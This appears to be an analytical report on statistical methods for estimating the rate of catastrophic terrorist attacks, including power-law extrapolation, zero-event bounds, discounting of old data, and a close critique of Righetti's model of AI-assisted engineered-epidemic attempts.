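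## Extrapolating from smaller attacks to catastrophic ones

Successful attacks that killed fewer people also provide evidence about catastrophic ones. The analyst counts how often attacks kill at least 10, 50 or 100 people, fits a curve to the counts and extends it beyond the largest attack on record. Researchers use similar methods to estimate how often very large floods and earthquakes happen. The curve gives the rate of attacks that kill at least a given number of people, so it already accounts for the chance that an attempt succeeds.

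### How a power law extends the record

Statisticians call the upper end of a distribution its tail. In a power-law tail, the chance that an attack kills x people is proportional to x^−α for every x above some threshold x_min, where α is the exponent. Of the attacks above the threshold, the share that kill at least x people is then

(x/x_min)^−(α − 1)

If deaths per attack follow a power law with an exponent (α) of 2.4, the share of attacks that kill at least a given number of people falls by a factor of 10^1.4, or about 25, each time that number rises tenfold. The factor is the same from 10 deaths to 100 as from 10,000 to 100,000. Under a bell curve, the share would fall faster and faster, and very large attacks would be practically impossible.

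Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, counted 994 attacks worldwide that killed at least ten people between 1968 and 2007, about 25 a year. They fitted an exponent of 2.4 ± 0.1. The table extends their count using that exponent and two others.

| Deaths | Exponent 2.2 | Exponent 2.4 | Exponent 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 | 1.6 a year | 1 a year | 0.6 a year |
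| At least 1,000 | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 25 years | 1 in 64 years |
| At least 10,000 | 1 in 160 years | 1 in 640 years | 1 in 2,500 years |
| At least 100,000 | 1 in 2,500 years | 1 in 16,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| At least 1,000,000 | 1 in 40,000 years | 1 in 400,000 years | 1 in 4 million years |

Estimated rates using exponents of 2.2 and 2.6 differ by a further factor of 2.5 with each tenfold increase in deaths, or about sixfold after two such increases and fortyfold after four.

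The power law predicts the number of attacks well for sizes that have occurred many times. With an exponent of 2.4, it predicts about 104 attacks with at least 50 deaths and 40 with at least 100. In a comment on the article, the statisticians Reich and Porter (2013) counted 102 attacks with more than 50 deaths and 33 with more than 100, excluding 11 September 2001.

### The chance of an attack like 11 September

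Clauset and Woodard tested whether the 11 September attacks were a statistical outlier among deadly terrorist attacks. They used a database of 13,274 such attacks kept by the RAND Corporation and the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism. For the size of the 11 September attack, they used the New York death toll of 2,749, and they removed that attack before fitting their models so that it could not affect the result. The largest remaining attack was the 2007 truck bombing at Sinjar in Iraq, which killed about 500 people.

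They chose a threshold of ten deaths by fitting a power law above each candidate value and keeping the value with the smallest gap between the fitted and observed distributions. The threshold matters because a power law does not fit small attacks. Starting at one death, it predicts that 4% of deadly attacks kill ten or more people, but 7.5% do, and it gives an 18% chance of an attack on the scale of 11 September in the 40 years. Starting at ten deaths, the expected number of such attacks is 994 × (2,749/10)^−1.4, or 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.38), or 32%.

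Clauset and Woodard also fitted a lognormal tail and a stretched exponential to the same data, and could not distinguish either from the power law with statistical tests, although both eventually fall faster than any power law. They measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which treats the record as a stand-in for all the attacks that might have happened. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew 13,274 attacks at random from the record, with repeats allowed, refitted the curve and recalculated the chance of a catastrophe. They then averaged the results.

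The table gives their estimates for the 40 years, with 90% ranges, and their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 at three assumed levels of terrorism.

| Tail, from ten deaths | 1968–2007 | 2012–2021, 400 deadly attacks a year | 2012–2021, 2,000 a year | 2012–2021, 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% (20–41%) | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% (12–27%) | 7% | 31% | 82% |
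| Lognormal | 11% (6–17%) | 4% | 19% | 64% |

When Clauset and Woodard let the threshold vary between rounds, the power-law estimate rose to 35% and its range widened to 18–67%. In 15% of the rounds the threshold fell to four or five deaths, and those rounds had an average exponent of 2.2. The same method applied to the Global Terrorism Database gave 53%, with a range of 12–85%. They concluded that an attack of this size was not statistically unlikely.

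The forecasts depend on the assumed level of terrorism at least as much as on the curve. The lowest level is roughly that of 1998 to 2002, and the middle level is roughly that of 2007. Mohler (2013), another commentator, used the Global Terrorism Database to forecast between 1,000 and 3,000 attacks with ten or more deaths over the decade. The middle level implies about 1,650 such attacks, which is within that range.

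No single attack between 2012 and 2021 killed 2,749 people. The closest was probably Islamic State's murder of captured recruits near Camp Speicher in Iraq in June 2014, which killed more than 1,000 by the Iraqi government's count. The group's massacres of Yazidis that August may have killed more than 2,749 in total, but they took place in many villages over several days. Schoenberg (2013), commenting on the article, notes that it can be extremely hard to decide where one terrorist event ends and the next begins, or whether an event is part of a war.

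A count of zero does little to show which curve is right. At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe was 54% under the power law and 81% under the lognormal, so a decade without one favours the lognormal by only 1.5 to 1. At 10,000 attacks a year, the ratio would be about 6 to 1.

### Whether small attacks should shape the tail

Reich and Porter refitted the data with a generalised Pareto distribution, which has one more parameter than a power law and can be unbounded or have a maximum. Using only attacks with more than 10 deaths, they estimated an 8.9% chance of an attack on the scale of 11 September. The estimate fell to 1% when they raised the threshold to 50 deaths, and to practically zero at 100 deaths, with a range reaching 0.2%. The fit at 100 deaths also implies a maximum death toll of around 3,000 to 4,000.

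A low threshold gives the analyst more data, but most of it comes from attacks that may have little in common with a catastrophe. Reich and Porter compare the problem to rainfall in the southern United States, where thunderstorms account for most rain but tropical storms cause most of the extremes. They prefer the higher threshold, but they grant that the power-law estimates are far less sensitive to this choice and that Clauset and Woodard's analysis is not inappropriate.

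Mohler found a similar problem with explosives, the weapon for which Clauset and Woodard estimated the highest chance, 37%. Their power law fit the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings poorly. When he let the exponent change at 80 deaths, the estimate dropped to about 4%, though only 43 bombings lay beyond the break. The evidence for a break was also modest, because a misfit that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

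The bootstrap ranges can be too narrow as well. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated data where they knew the true value. In two of their six set-ups, the 90% ranges contained that value only 64% and 71% of the time.

If one process produces all attacks, Reich and Porter's near-zero estimate is hard to accept, because an attack on the scale of 11 September did happen. The power law gave such an attack a 30% chance and Reich and Porter's strictest fit gave it at most about 0.2%, so the event favours the power law by at least 150 to 1. They can reply that 11 September came from a different process, but then the other 13,273 attacks provide almost no information about how often such an event happens, and the analyst has to estimate the rate from one event in 40 years.

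### Chemical, biological and radiological incidents

Mohtadi and Murshid (2009), in *The risk of catastrophic terrorism*, took the deadliest day of terrorism in each half-year from 1968 to 2006 and fitted a generalised extreme value distribution, which approximates the distribution of the largest of many independent values. Its shape parameter, ξ, determines whether the tail has an upper limit (ξ below zero) or is heavy and unlimited (ξ above zero). They also let the distribution change over time because attacks were becoming deadlier.

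Mohtadi and Murshid's estimate of ξ was positive when they used raw death counts and negative when they used the logarithms. A negative ξ implies an upper limit on deaths. Mohtadi and Murshid suppose that the truth lies in between, and consider an upper limit reasonable because most attacks involve conventional weapons. Across their models, the estimated yearly chance of a day with 10,000 deaths ranged from zero to 6%.

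For unconventional weapons, they compiled 450 incidents between 1950 and 2005, excluding hoaxes and accidents. They could not model deaths because too few of these incidents killed many people, so they modelled casualties from 1977 onward instead. The table gives their estimates of the chance each year that at least the stated number of people are killed or injured in a single day.

| Casualties in one day | Chemical, biological or radiological | Conventional |
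|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28% | 56% |
| 5,000 | 11% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 3% |

The rate of attacks with unconventional weapons falls only about fourfold when the casualty threshold rises from 1,000 to 10,000. For deaths, a power law with exponent 2.4 gives a 25-fold drop for the same tenfold increase. Mohtadi and Murshid (2009), in *Risk Analysis of Chemical, Biological, or Radionuclear Threats*, estimated the chance of an attack with 5,000 casualties at between 10% and 30%, and rising.

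The years since do not support these figures. A yearly chance of 28% implies an average of 6.6 attacks with 1,000 casualties over the 20 years from 2006 to 2025. There was at most one, and only if the sarin attack on Ghouta counts. The chance of so few was about 1%. No non-state attack with these weapons is known to have caused 5,000 casualties in that time, which had a 10% chance if the estimate of 11% a year was right. One likely reason for the high estimates is the Tokyo subway attack, which injured thousands of people but killed 13, and would weigh heavily in so small a set of large incidents.

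*Analyzing Catastrophic Terrorist Events* (Mohtadi and Murshid, 2007) forecast an unconventional attack on the scale of the Tokyo sarin attack by 2009 if trends continued, but none occurred. Its forecasts for conventional attacks were more accurate. It predicted an attack with 1,000 deaths within ten years, which the 2014 Camp Speicher massacre would satisfy, and nothing on the scale of 11 September any time soon.

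Casualties are a poor guide to deaths from chemical and biological weapons. Clauset and Woodard fitted deaths by weapon type and estimated a 2.3% chance (range 0–8.5%) of a chemical or biological attack killing 2,749 people during the 40 years. That is about one such attack in 1,700 years.

### An epidemic is not a larger bomb

These methods all assume that whatever produces ordinary attacks also produces catastrophic ones. For conventional weapons, this can overestimate the chance of very deadly attacks. Clauset and Woodard's curve for knives gives a 0.9% chance that somebody would have killed 2,749 people with knives in one attack between 1968 and 2007. Mohler calculates that, with an exponent of 2.4 and as many attacks as in the record, the deadliest would exceed about 12,000 deaths 5% of the time and 37,000 deaths 1% of the time. He asks whether knives or guns could do that. A bomb or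 a gunman can only kill people within reach, and a group has limited money and members, so above some size the attack rate must fall faster than a power law predicts. Schoenberg suggests using a tapered Pareto distribution, a power law with an exponential cut-off that earthquake researchers use, and notes that 11 September might be an outlier under it.

The effect of capping deaths per attack depends on the power-law exponent. At 2.4, a cap of 10,000 deaths instead of the world's population lowers the average number of deaths per attack by only about 6%. But Clauset and Woodard found an exponent of about 1.9 for international attacks before 1998. When the exponent is below 2, each tenfold range of attack sizes adds more expected deaths than the range below it, and the average is infinite without a cap. At 1.93, raising the cap from 10,000 deaths to the world's population increases the average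 more than fourfold. The expected harm then depends mostly on the cap, which cannot be estimated from the data.

Extrapolating from smaller attacks can underestimate the risk from contagious pathogens. Suppose each infected person infects R others on average. If R is 0.5, an attack that infects 100 people leads to 200 infections in all (100 + 50 + 25 and so on), and if R is 0.9 it leads to 1,000. If R is above 1, each round of infection tends to be larger than the last until immunity or public health measures stop the growth. A small difference in R can therefore determine whether an outbreak stays local or kills millions. Records of bombings, anthrax attacks and toxin attacks contain no information about R.

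The power law with exponent 2.4 gives a 0.16% yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 10,000 people, and Righetti's baseline estimate for a deliberate epidemic of at least that size is 0.15%. The match is a coincidence, since the attacks behind the power law include no epidemics. Attacks that kill at least 10,000 people kill 35,000 on average under the power law, while Righetti's figures imply an average of 1.3 million. Expected deaths are about 55 a year under the power law and 2,000 under Righetti's figures.

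Attackers' aims differ too. Gill (2013) points out that terrorists mostly want to spread fear and kill as a means to it. In May 2013 two men killed one soldier in a London street and drew far more attention in Western countries than attacks in Iraq that killed 449 people a week earlier. If most attackers are not trying to kill as many people as possible, their death tolls are weak evidence about the few who are.

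### What the modellers reply, and where the method holds

Clauset and Woodard anticipated much of this. They argue that regular patterns can emerge from many independent local events, just as birth rates stay regular although each conception is a matter of chance. Earlier work had found the power-law pattern across weapon types, over four decades, and in both rich and poor countries. When they fitted only the attacks before 1998, which were mainly international, they got a 48% chance of an attack on the scale of 11 September over the period, so an analyst using the method in 1998 would have taken such an attack seriously. They concede that it would be foolish to believe strictly in a single unchanging process. In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), they accept that the commentators' responses highlight how difficult accurate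 estimates are.

This is a good defence for bombs, guns, fire and other conventional means. Extending the curve by one tenfold step from the largest recorded attacks, to several thousand deaths or perhaps 10,000, is reasonable if the analyst reports results for several curves and thresholds. Beyond that, the estimate depends mostly on the choice of exponent and cap.

Extrapolation is weaker for chemical weapons because very few of the hundreds of attacks were deadly. The data can't support a range much narrower than Clauset and Woodard's 0–8.5%, which also covers toxins and non-contagious biological agents. Radiological attacks have caused too few deaths to fit a curve.

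This method fails for nuclear explosives and contagious pathogens because there are no smaller attacks of the same kind to extrapolate from. Mohtadi and Murshid left nuclear weapons out of their analysis, writing that their best forecast of a nuclear strike is zero because standard techniques cannot predict what has never been seen. For both weapons, the analyst has to estimate the number of attempts and their chance of success separately.

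## Checking whether the rate was constant and the events independent

Terrorism violates both assumptions of the Poisson process, that attacks are independent and that their rate is constant. Deadly attacks worldwide rose about fivefold from around 2000 to 2007, by the levels Clauset and Woodard used in their forecasts. Analysts can't detect such changes in a record with no attacks, because 50 years of zeros look the same whether or not the rate was constant. They have to ask instead how much their estimate would differ if the assumptions were wrong.

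### Attacks that come in waves

Wars and violent ideologies can raise or lower the danger from many groups at once. A simple model multiplies the average rate λ by an unknown factor G that applies to the whole period. G follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/r, where r is called the dispersion parameter, so when r is small, G can be far from 1. The number of attacks then follows a negative binomial distribution, which is overdispersed, meaning that it has a larger variance than a Poisson distribution with the same mean.

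Writing m for the expected number of events, λT, the chance of an empty record is

P(no events) = (1 + m/r)^(−r)

This approaches exp(−m) as r grows. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives the upper bound

m = r × (20^(1/r) − 1)

| Dispersion parameter r | Standard deviation of G | Bound on the expected number | Bound for 50 years, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waves | 0 | 3.0 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 4.1 | 0.08 |
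| 2 | 0.71 | 6.9 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 19 | 0.38 |

When r is 1, the factor G is below 0.1 about 10% of the time. Fifty years without a release could therefore be a period when the rate was unusually low, even if the long-run average is 19 releases per 50 years.

The higher bounds apply to the long-run average rate. The bound of 0.06 is still correct for the rate during those 50 years, because events within the period follow an ordinary Poisson process. An official planning for next year can use 0.06 if the conditions that kept attempts rare are likely to last. If those conditions might end, the higher bound is more relevant.

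Variation from year to year raises the bound much less. If each of the 50 years has its own independent factor, good and bad years largely average out, and even with r at 1 the bound rises only from 3.00 to 3.09. Waves of intermediate length give bounds in between. For n separate waves, the bound is the same as for one wave with a dispersion parameter of n × r, so with r at 1, five decade-long waves give 4.1 and two 25-year waves give 6.9.

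An analyst can look for waves in a record of lesser events. Suppose, using invented figures, that plots to acquire some weapon numbered 2, 9, 3, 14 and 2 in five successive decades. The mean is 6, and the sum of the squared distances from the mean, divided by the mean, is 19. With a constant rate, this figure would average about 4 and would reach 19 less than once in 1,000 times. The best simple estimate of r is the squared mean divided by the excess of the variance over the mean, or 36/22.5 = 1.6. If releases came in the same decade-long waves, the bound on their rate would be 0.073 a year, only a fifth above the simple bound.

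That is reassuring, but a change in how newspapers or police report plots would look just like a wave. A condition that lasted all five decades would also not show up in the data, and such conditions loosen the bound most.

Attacks can also cluster because one leads to another. The computer model in the US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment of bioterrorism risk allowed for this. In an appendix to a 2008 National Research Council review, Alan Washburn describes the model as a Poisson process of incidents, each of which may involve several attacks. With no incidents in 50 years, the bound of 0.06 a year applies to incidents. If each incident involved three attacks on average, the bound on attacks would be 0.18 a year.

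Waves weaken conclusions drawn from other methods too. The combined forecast in the Lugar survey implied 2.8 attacks in 20 years, and a Poisson process with that mean would produce none only 6% of the time. With a single wave over the period, the chance of no attacks is 18% if r is 2 and 27% if r is 1, so the absence of attacks is weaker evidence that the experts' forecast was too high. When the analyst pools weapon types, a wave that affects all four makes their counts rise together, so the table contains fewer independent observations than it appears to.

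The uniform prior breaks down when releases come in waves. After 50 empty years, the posterior mean is 0.020 releases a year without waves, but it rises to 0.033 with r at 5 and becomes infinite with r at 2, because the empty record is then only weak evidence against very high rates. With the informative prior, which has a mean of one release in 900 years, the posterior mean stays at about 0.10% a year even with r at 1.

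### Discounting years when conditions were different

Waves eventually pass, but some changes are permanent. If capable AI systems can now help an attacker, the 50 years before them may be poor evidence about the years to come. An analyst who thinks the old record is partly relevant can give it partial weight. The usual method is the power prior, which raises the probability of the old data to a power δ between 0 and 1 before combining it with anything newer. For k events in T years,

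(λ^k × exp(−λT))^δ = λ^(δk) × exp(−δλT)

so the old record counts as δk events in δT years. With δ at 0.2, 50 empty years count as 10.

| Years that the empty record counts as | Upper bound per year | Mean, uniform prior | Mean, informative prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0011 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.0011 |

If only one year with capable AI counts, the upper bound is three releases a year. Nobody would have guessed a rate that high, so the record doesn't narrow the analyst's estimate.

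The last column looks stable only because the informative prior carries as much weight as 450 years of observation. If experts had the old conditions in mind when they estimated its mean, the prior needs to be discounted as much as the record does.

Some analysts give each year less weight the longer ago it was. If the weight halves every ten years, 50 years count as 14, and the bound is 0.21 a year. A longer record would hardly lower the bound, because even an infinitely long one would count as only 14.4 years.

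Choosing δ is a judgement. When events are plentiful, a large difference between the old and new rates is a sign that the old data should get little weight, but if neither period has any events, the data can't show such a difference. Analysts should therefore show the result for several values of δ.

Discounting the old record makes it weaker evidence but doesn't imply that the rate has risen or fallen. Suppose an analyst thinks that releases have become seven times as likely. Multiplying the old bound by seven gives 0.42 a year, and discounting the 50 years to about seven gives the same figure. With the informative prior, though, multiplying raises the mean from 0.1% to 0.7% a year, while discounting leaves it near 0.11%, so an analyst who expects a rise but only discounts will badly understate the rate.

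### What may have changed, and what probably has not

A new technology may greatly change the chance that an attempt results in a release while the wish to kill thousands of strangers stays as rare as before. Old data can then still help estimate how many people will try, even if they are nearly useless for estimating how many will succeed.

Righetti's 13 cases of individual plotters, for instance, give 0.41 attempts a year, with an upper 95% bound of 0.65. Suppose the analyst keeps this record at full weight but estimates the chance of success from new laboratory trials, in which people use current AI systems, instead of from the old failures. If those trials supported a chance of success of at most 5% (an invented figure), the expected rate of successes would be at most about 0.033 a year. That is about ninety times tighter than the bound of three a year from a single year's record.

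The attempt record also needs some discounting. Giving it a fifth of its full weight, as if it were 2.6 cases in 6.4 years, leaves the estimate at 0.41 a year but widens its range. Plots missing from the public record are a more serious source of error. The rate may also rise if better chances of success lead more people to try, as Righetti assumes.

The chance of success can be divided into steps in the same way. AI advice might help someone in a laboratory without changing how a virus spreads once released, so records of natural outbreaks keep their full weight for estimating spread. The analyst should discount old evidence only for the steps that the new technology affects.

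### Attackers who respond to defences

A deeper objection is that there is no fixed rate to estimate, because attackers choose what to do after looking at the defences. The National Research Council (2008) raised this objection to the DHS assessment, arguing that treating events as random is appropriate for natural disasters but a fundamental mistake for the decisions of intelligent opponents. It wrote that the probability of a terrorist choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It advised against using the assessment until DHS had corrected this and other faults.

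The committee wanted DHS to delete the stage of its model that estimates how often terrorist groups begin an attack, and the stage for repeated attacks. It believed that a first attack would change every assumption and parameter value, so the earlier analysis would no longer apply. If so, the tables showing how one event raises the estimate under different priors are of little use, because the rate they update would no longer hold after the event. The committee's view seems too strong as a general rule. Aum Shinrikyo's biological releases, for example, led to no new defences because nobody outside the group recognised them at the time.

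The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the review, describes an alternative model with three moves. The government chooses its defences, the attacker sees them and picks the attack that does the most damage, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. The attacker's choice is an output of the model. The committee calls this approach very conservative because the government prepares for the worst attack available.

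*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives examples in which an attacker's response to experts' estimates makes those estimates wrong or right. In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker reads the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defenders will be ready and the bottom two because they look too hard, so he chooses the third. The two attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. In another, an attacker who is unsure what would work picks whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would correctly predict his choice.

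Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another example, plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance, and the attacker can try only one. Without more information, he tries B. If he can find out in advance whether B will work, but not whether A will, he tries B 60% of the time and A 40%. A defender who had put everything into stopping B would then save 540,000 lives on average, compared with 576,000 for a defender who had set up weaker protection against both.

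Now suppose the attacker can research both plans first and gives up if neither will work. The chance of an attempt falls from 100% to 72%, but every attempt succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%. An analyst who saw attempts fall and assumed a constant chance of success would wrongly conclude that the danger had fallen by 28%.

Past success rates can mislead in a similar way. In Brown and Cox's hypothetical record, 46% of type A attacks succeeded but only 11% of type B, because skilled attackers mostly chose A and unskilled ones B. Within each group, B worked about twice as often as A, so if defenders strengthen protection against A and attackers switch to B, more attacks succeed. The share of known biological plots that led to an attack, about a fifth in Righetti's table, has the same weakness, because it reflects who has attempted biological attacks so far.

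Brown and Cox both sat on the National Research Council committee, so the two criticisms are not independent. The main reply to them comes from Ezell and colleagues, whose 2010 article Brown and Cox quote. Ezell's group treats every probability as a description of what the analyst currently knows. In their view, forecasting a terrorist's choice is the same kind of task as forecasting a storm, and expected harm is a useful first indicator of risk. DHS complained that some of the committee's recommendations strayed far from the review of methods it had requested.

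Ezell later objected that Brown and Cox had merely repackaged limitations his own article had listed. Brown and Cox (2011) reply in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that he refuted none of their examples. They also reject the suggestion that intelligence analysts could fix the estimates by allowing for what terrorists know. They think such adjustments may be worse than useless when the attacker knows something the analysts do not.

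Ezell's group is right that an analyst can assign a probability to anything, including an opponent's choice, but the examples show that this probability can change as soon as someone acts on it. A Newswise press release, *risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, describes a middle position, held by researchers who would keep probabilistic methods for attackers' capabilities, targets' weaknesses and the consequences of attacks, but drop them for attackers' decisions.

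That division works for deciding where to put defences, but much less well for estimating how much harm a new technology adds. The committee's models start with someone who already intends to attack, so they can rank the options but can't estimate the number of attacks per year. Without that number, we can't calculate the expected yearly harm and compare it with the cost of a safeguard. The committee recognised part of this problem when it criticised DHS for publishing only relative risks, arguing that officials need some sense of how large the probabilities are.

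The objection is also stronger for some rates than for others. A group's choice of weapon depends heavily on the defences it sees, while the total number of people who want to kill on a large scale probably depends on them less. An analyst can therefore trust a rate for all mass-casualty attempts more than a rate for a single pathogen. Either estimate holds only for the defences that were in place, so a low rate recorded under strict controls does not justify lifting them.

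### Models that nobody can test

The Defense Department asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, whether models could anticipate terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009) found no credible method. It argued that nobody can validate a predictive model of an event that has not occurred, and that nobody should rely on an unvalidated model.

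JASON also gave an example to show how much a simple model assumes. It took a power law that Clauset and colleagues had fitted to deaths from terrorism, assumed a constant 240 deadly attacks a year, and calculated a chance of about 7% that an attack on the scale of 11 September would occur somewhere within ten years. It called the assumption of a constant frequency naive. With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, roughly the 2007 level, the same formula gives 43%.

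JASON is particularly worried about old data because terrorists adapt. It cites the makers of roadside bombs in Iraq, who kept changing their methods as soldiers found countermeasures, and the arrival of mobile phones and the internet, which changed how groups communicate.

Taken literally, JASON's standard would rule out every rate for a contagious release, as well as the committee's equally untested models of attackers' choices. Officials would still have to decide about safeguards. JASON itself allows models that help experts think without predicting anything. A calculation showing that the bound rises from 0.06 to 3 a year when old data lose their relevance is useful for that purpose, whether or not either figure is a good forecast.

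For bioterrorism, JASON proposes collecting data on events between the common and the catastrophic, including hoaxes, threats and attempts to get restricted materials, and checking whether these correlate with failed and small attacks. Analysts could test the correlations against new data every year. They would still have to assume that the largest attacks follow the same pattern, and groups may distort the record on purpose. JASON notes, for example, that Iraq under Saddam Hussein had reasons to exaggerate its weapons.

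### Records that only survivors can keep

Even a long and complete record under constant conditions is unreliable for attacks that would kill everyone. People who count such attacks will always find zero, whatever the rate, because nobody would survive one to count it. This is a form of survivorship bias, and philosophers disagree about how far to correct for it. On one view, the empty record is no evidence that the rate is low.

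Survivorship bias is a reason to distrust a count of zero human extinctions, but it almost vanishes for smaller catastrophes, because nearly everyone is still there to record them. Even an epidemic with 1.3 million deaths, the average in Righetti's baseline, would kill only 0.016% of the world's population. The bias therefore gives almost no reason to distrust the count of zero deliberate epidemics since 1976.

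## How published AI risk estimates set their attempt rates

Few published estimates of AI misuse risk state an attempt rate. The main exception is Righetti's report on lone attackers and very small groups who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. His model multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with the education and money to try. L is the chance that such a person could make a virus under good laboratory conditions, and O is the chance that they could also get past practical obstacles such as the police. R is the attempt rate per person, meaning the share of people who make an attempt in a given year, though Righetti calls it the radicalization rate. E is the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

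He estimates the first four quantities separately for three groups. The last two rows of the table multiply his central values.

| | Doctorates in laboratory biology | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus (L) | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Get past practical obstacles (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
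| Attempts per year | 0.045 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Releases per year | 0.0059 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |

The releases add up to 0.0079 a year. Multiplying that by E (20%) gives a 0.16% yearly chance of an epidemic, close to his published 0.15%. Doctorate holders make fewer than 2% of the attempts in this model but account for about three-quarters of the releases, so the baseline depends mostly on how often they try.

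The group sizes matter too, because the rates are per person. For science graduates, Righetti starts with 435,000 US degrees a year and multiplies by 25 year-groups, after discounting older ones. He then multiplies by 0.6 for the share with enough savings and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. That gives 23 million, which he rounds to 20 million. One of his reviewers questioned the savings adjustment, asking why a plotter couldn't take out a loan.

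### Four routes to the attempt rate

Righetti estimates R in four ways: from past attempts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, from other kinds of rare violence, from the number of people with extreme beliefs, and from a survey of forecasters. The table gives the results for science graduates, in attempts per million people per year. The last column uses the counts and exposures in his appendix.

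| Route | Rate in the main text | Rate from the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Past CBRN cases | about 0.01 | 0.003 to 0.01 |
| Plots against US presidents | about 0.1 | 0.0025 |
| Extreme beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01, as a lower bound | 0.00003 to 0.008, median 0.0005 |
| Forecasting survey | 0.01 to 100, as an upper bound | 0.01 to 10, median 0.1 |

The first row has a range because the main text counts fewer relevant cases than the appendix does. The appendix's exposure figure assumes there were always as many graduates as there are now, but by Righetti's own figures the number has grown by 2.2% to 2.5% a year. Allowing for that growth over 30 years cuts the exposure by a little under 30% and raises the rate by about 40%, a small change compared with the effect of the disagreement over which cases to count. As a separate check, Righetti uses a published list of 15 people who might have wanted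 to kill on a huge scale. He accepts three as close matches and guesses that between 0.5 and three science graduates per 20-year generation would attempt an epidemic, or 0.001 to 0.007 per million.

The assassination figure in the main text is about forty times too high because of the misstated denominator. The appendix also compares epidemic attempts with other violence. Six airline pilots tried to kill themselves along with their passengers between 1970 and 2024, which he converts to 0.3 per million pilots per year. He uses a recent count of 333,000 pilots for the whole period, so the true rate is higher. Mass shootings in the United States come to 0.08 per million adults per year. He writes that epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than all of these. Taken at face value, the comparison with shootings alone would put the rate below 0.008. Yet he assumes that epidemic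 attempts are about as common as publicly listed plots against presidents, because databases probably miss many attempts. That may be right, but it means his estimate of 0.1 is based on a judgement about unrecorded plots.

For the third route, Righetti multiplies a chain of shares:

- Between 0.05% and 0.5% of the 210 million working-age Americans hold beliefs that could justify an epidemic, such as hatred of humanity. He gauges the size of these groups partly from the membership of online forums.
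- Between 2% and 8% of those people support a violent version of the belief, or up to four times as many if extreme beliefs attract more violent people.
- Each year between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 of the violent supporters acts.
- Between 10% and 50% of those who act choose an epidemic.

The median result is 0.1 attempts a year in the United States. The third step has a hundredfold range because the rate depends on what counts as acting. About one in 6,000 American supporters of suicide bombing joined a jihadist group abroad each year, while about one in 650,000 supporters of far-right political murder killed someone. He treats the result as a lower bound because many attackers have no worked-out ideology.

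The same calculation gives a mean of 0.46 attempts a year, nearly five times the median. Righetti's table gives an average wait of 47 years for one attempt, far longer than the two years or so that a rate of 0.46 a year would suggest. Both numbers are correct, because the average rate depends mostly on the possibility that attempts are common, while the average wait depends mostly on the possibility that they are very rare. The average rate is the right one for calculating expected harm.

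In the survey, 68 experts and forecasters estimated what share of each group would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to make a weapon that could start an epidemic. The median estimates were 0.1 per million for people without expertise and 10 per million for people with biology doctorates. Two respondents answered one in 1,000, which would mean 150 people a year among those with doctorates. Righetti thinks some respondents misread the question, and he gives the survey less weight than the other methods.

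The respondents' other answers are also a reason to doubt this rate. Ten attempts per million people a year, among 150,000 doctorate holders, is 1.5 attempts a year. If each had a 2.6% chance of ending in an epidemic, as Righetti estimates, the chance of an epidemic would be about 4% a year. But the median respondent in the same survey put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, including laboratory accidents. Either the respondents think success is much less likely than Righetti does, or they did not check one answer against the other. The historical record doesn't rule out 4% a year, which is still below the 6% upper bound from 50 years without a release.

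### The rates he chose

| Group | Chosen rate per million per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 0.3 | 0.03 to 3 |
| Science graduates | 0.03 | 0.003 to 0.3 |
| Everyone else | 0.01 | 0.003 to 0.3 |

Each range spans a factor of 100. The last one looks like a copying error, because it is identical to the graduates' range even though its central value, 0.01, is a third of theirs. A hundredfold range centred on 0.01 would run from 0.001 to 0.1.

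The graduates' rate in the model differs even more from the one in the appendix. There, Righetti averages the incident-based and belief-based estimates and concludes that the chance of an attempt is one in a billion per person per year, or 0.001 per million people. The model uses 0.03 per million, which is 30 times higher. Righetti says the appendix rate would mean one attempt every 25 years among 20 million graduates, but the correct figure is one every 50 years. At the model's rate, there would be one about every 20 months.

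Setting the attempt rate to 0.001 for graduates and the general public lowers the baseline risk only slightly, from 0.16% to 0.12% a year, because doctorate holders account for most of it. In the AI scenario, AI mostly helps the other two groups, and with so few of them trying, the additional deaths fall from 12,000 a year to about 2,000. A reader who checks only whether the baseline looks reasonable would miss this sixfold difference in the figure that matters for AI policy.

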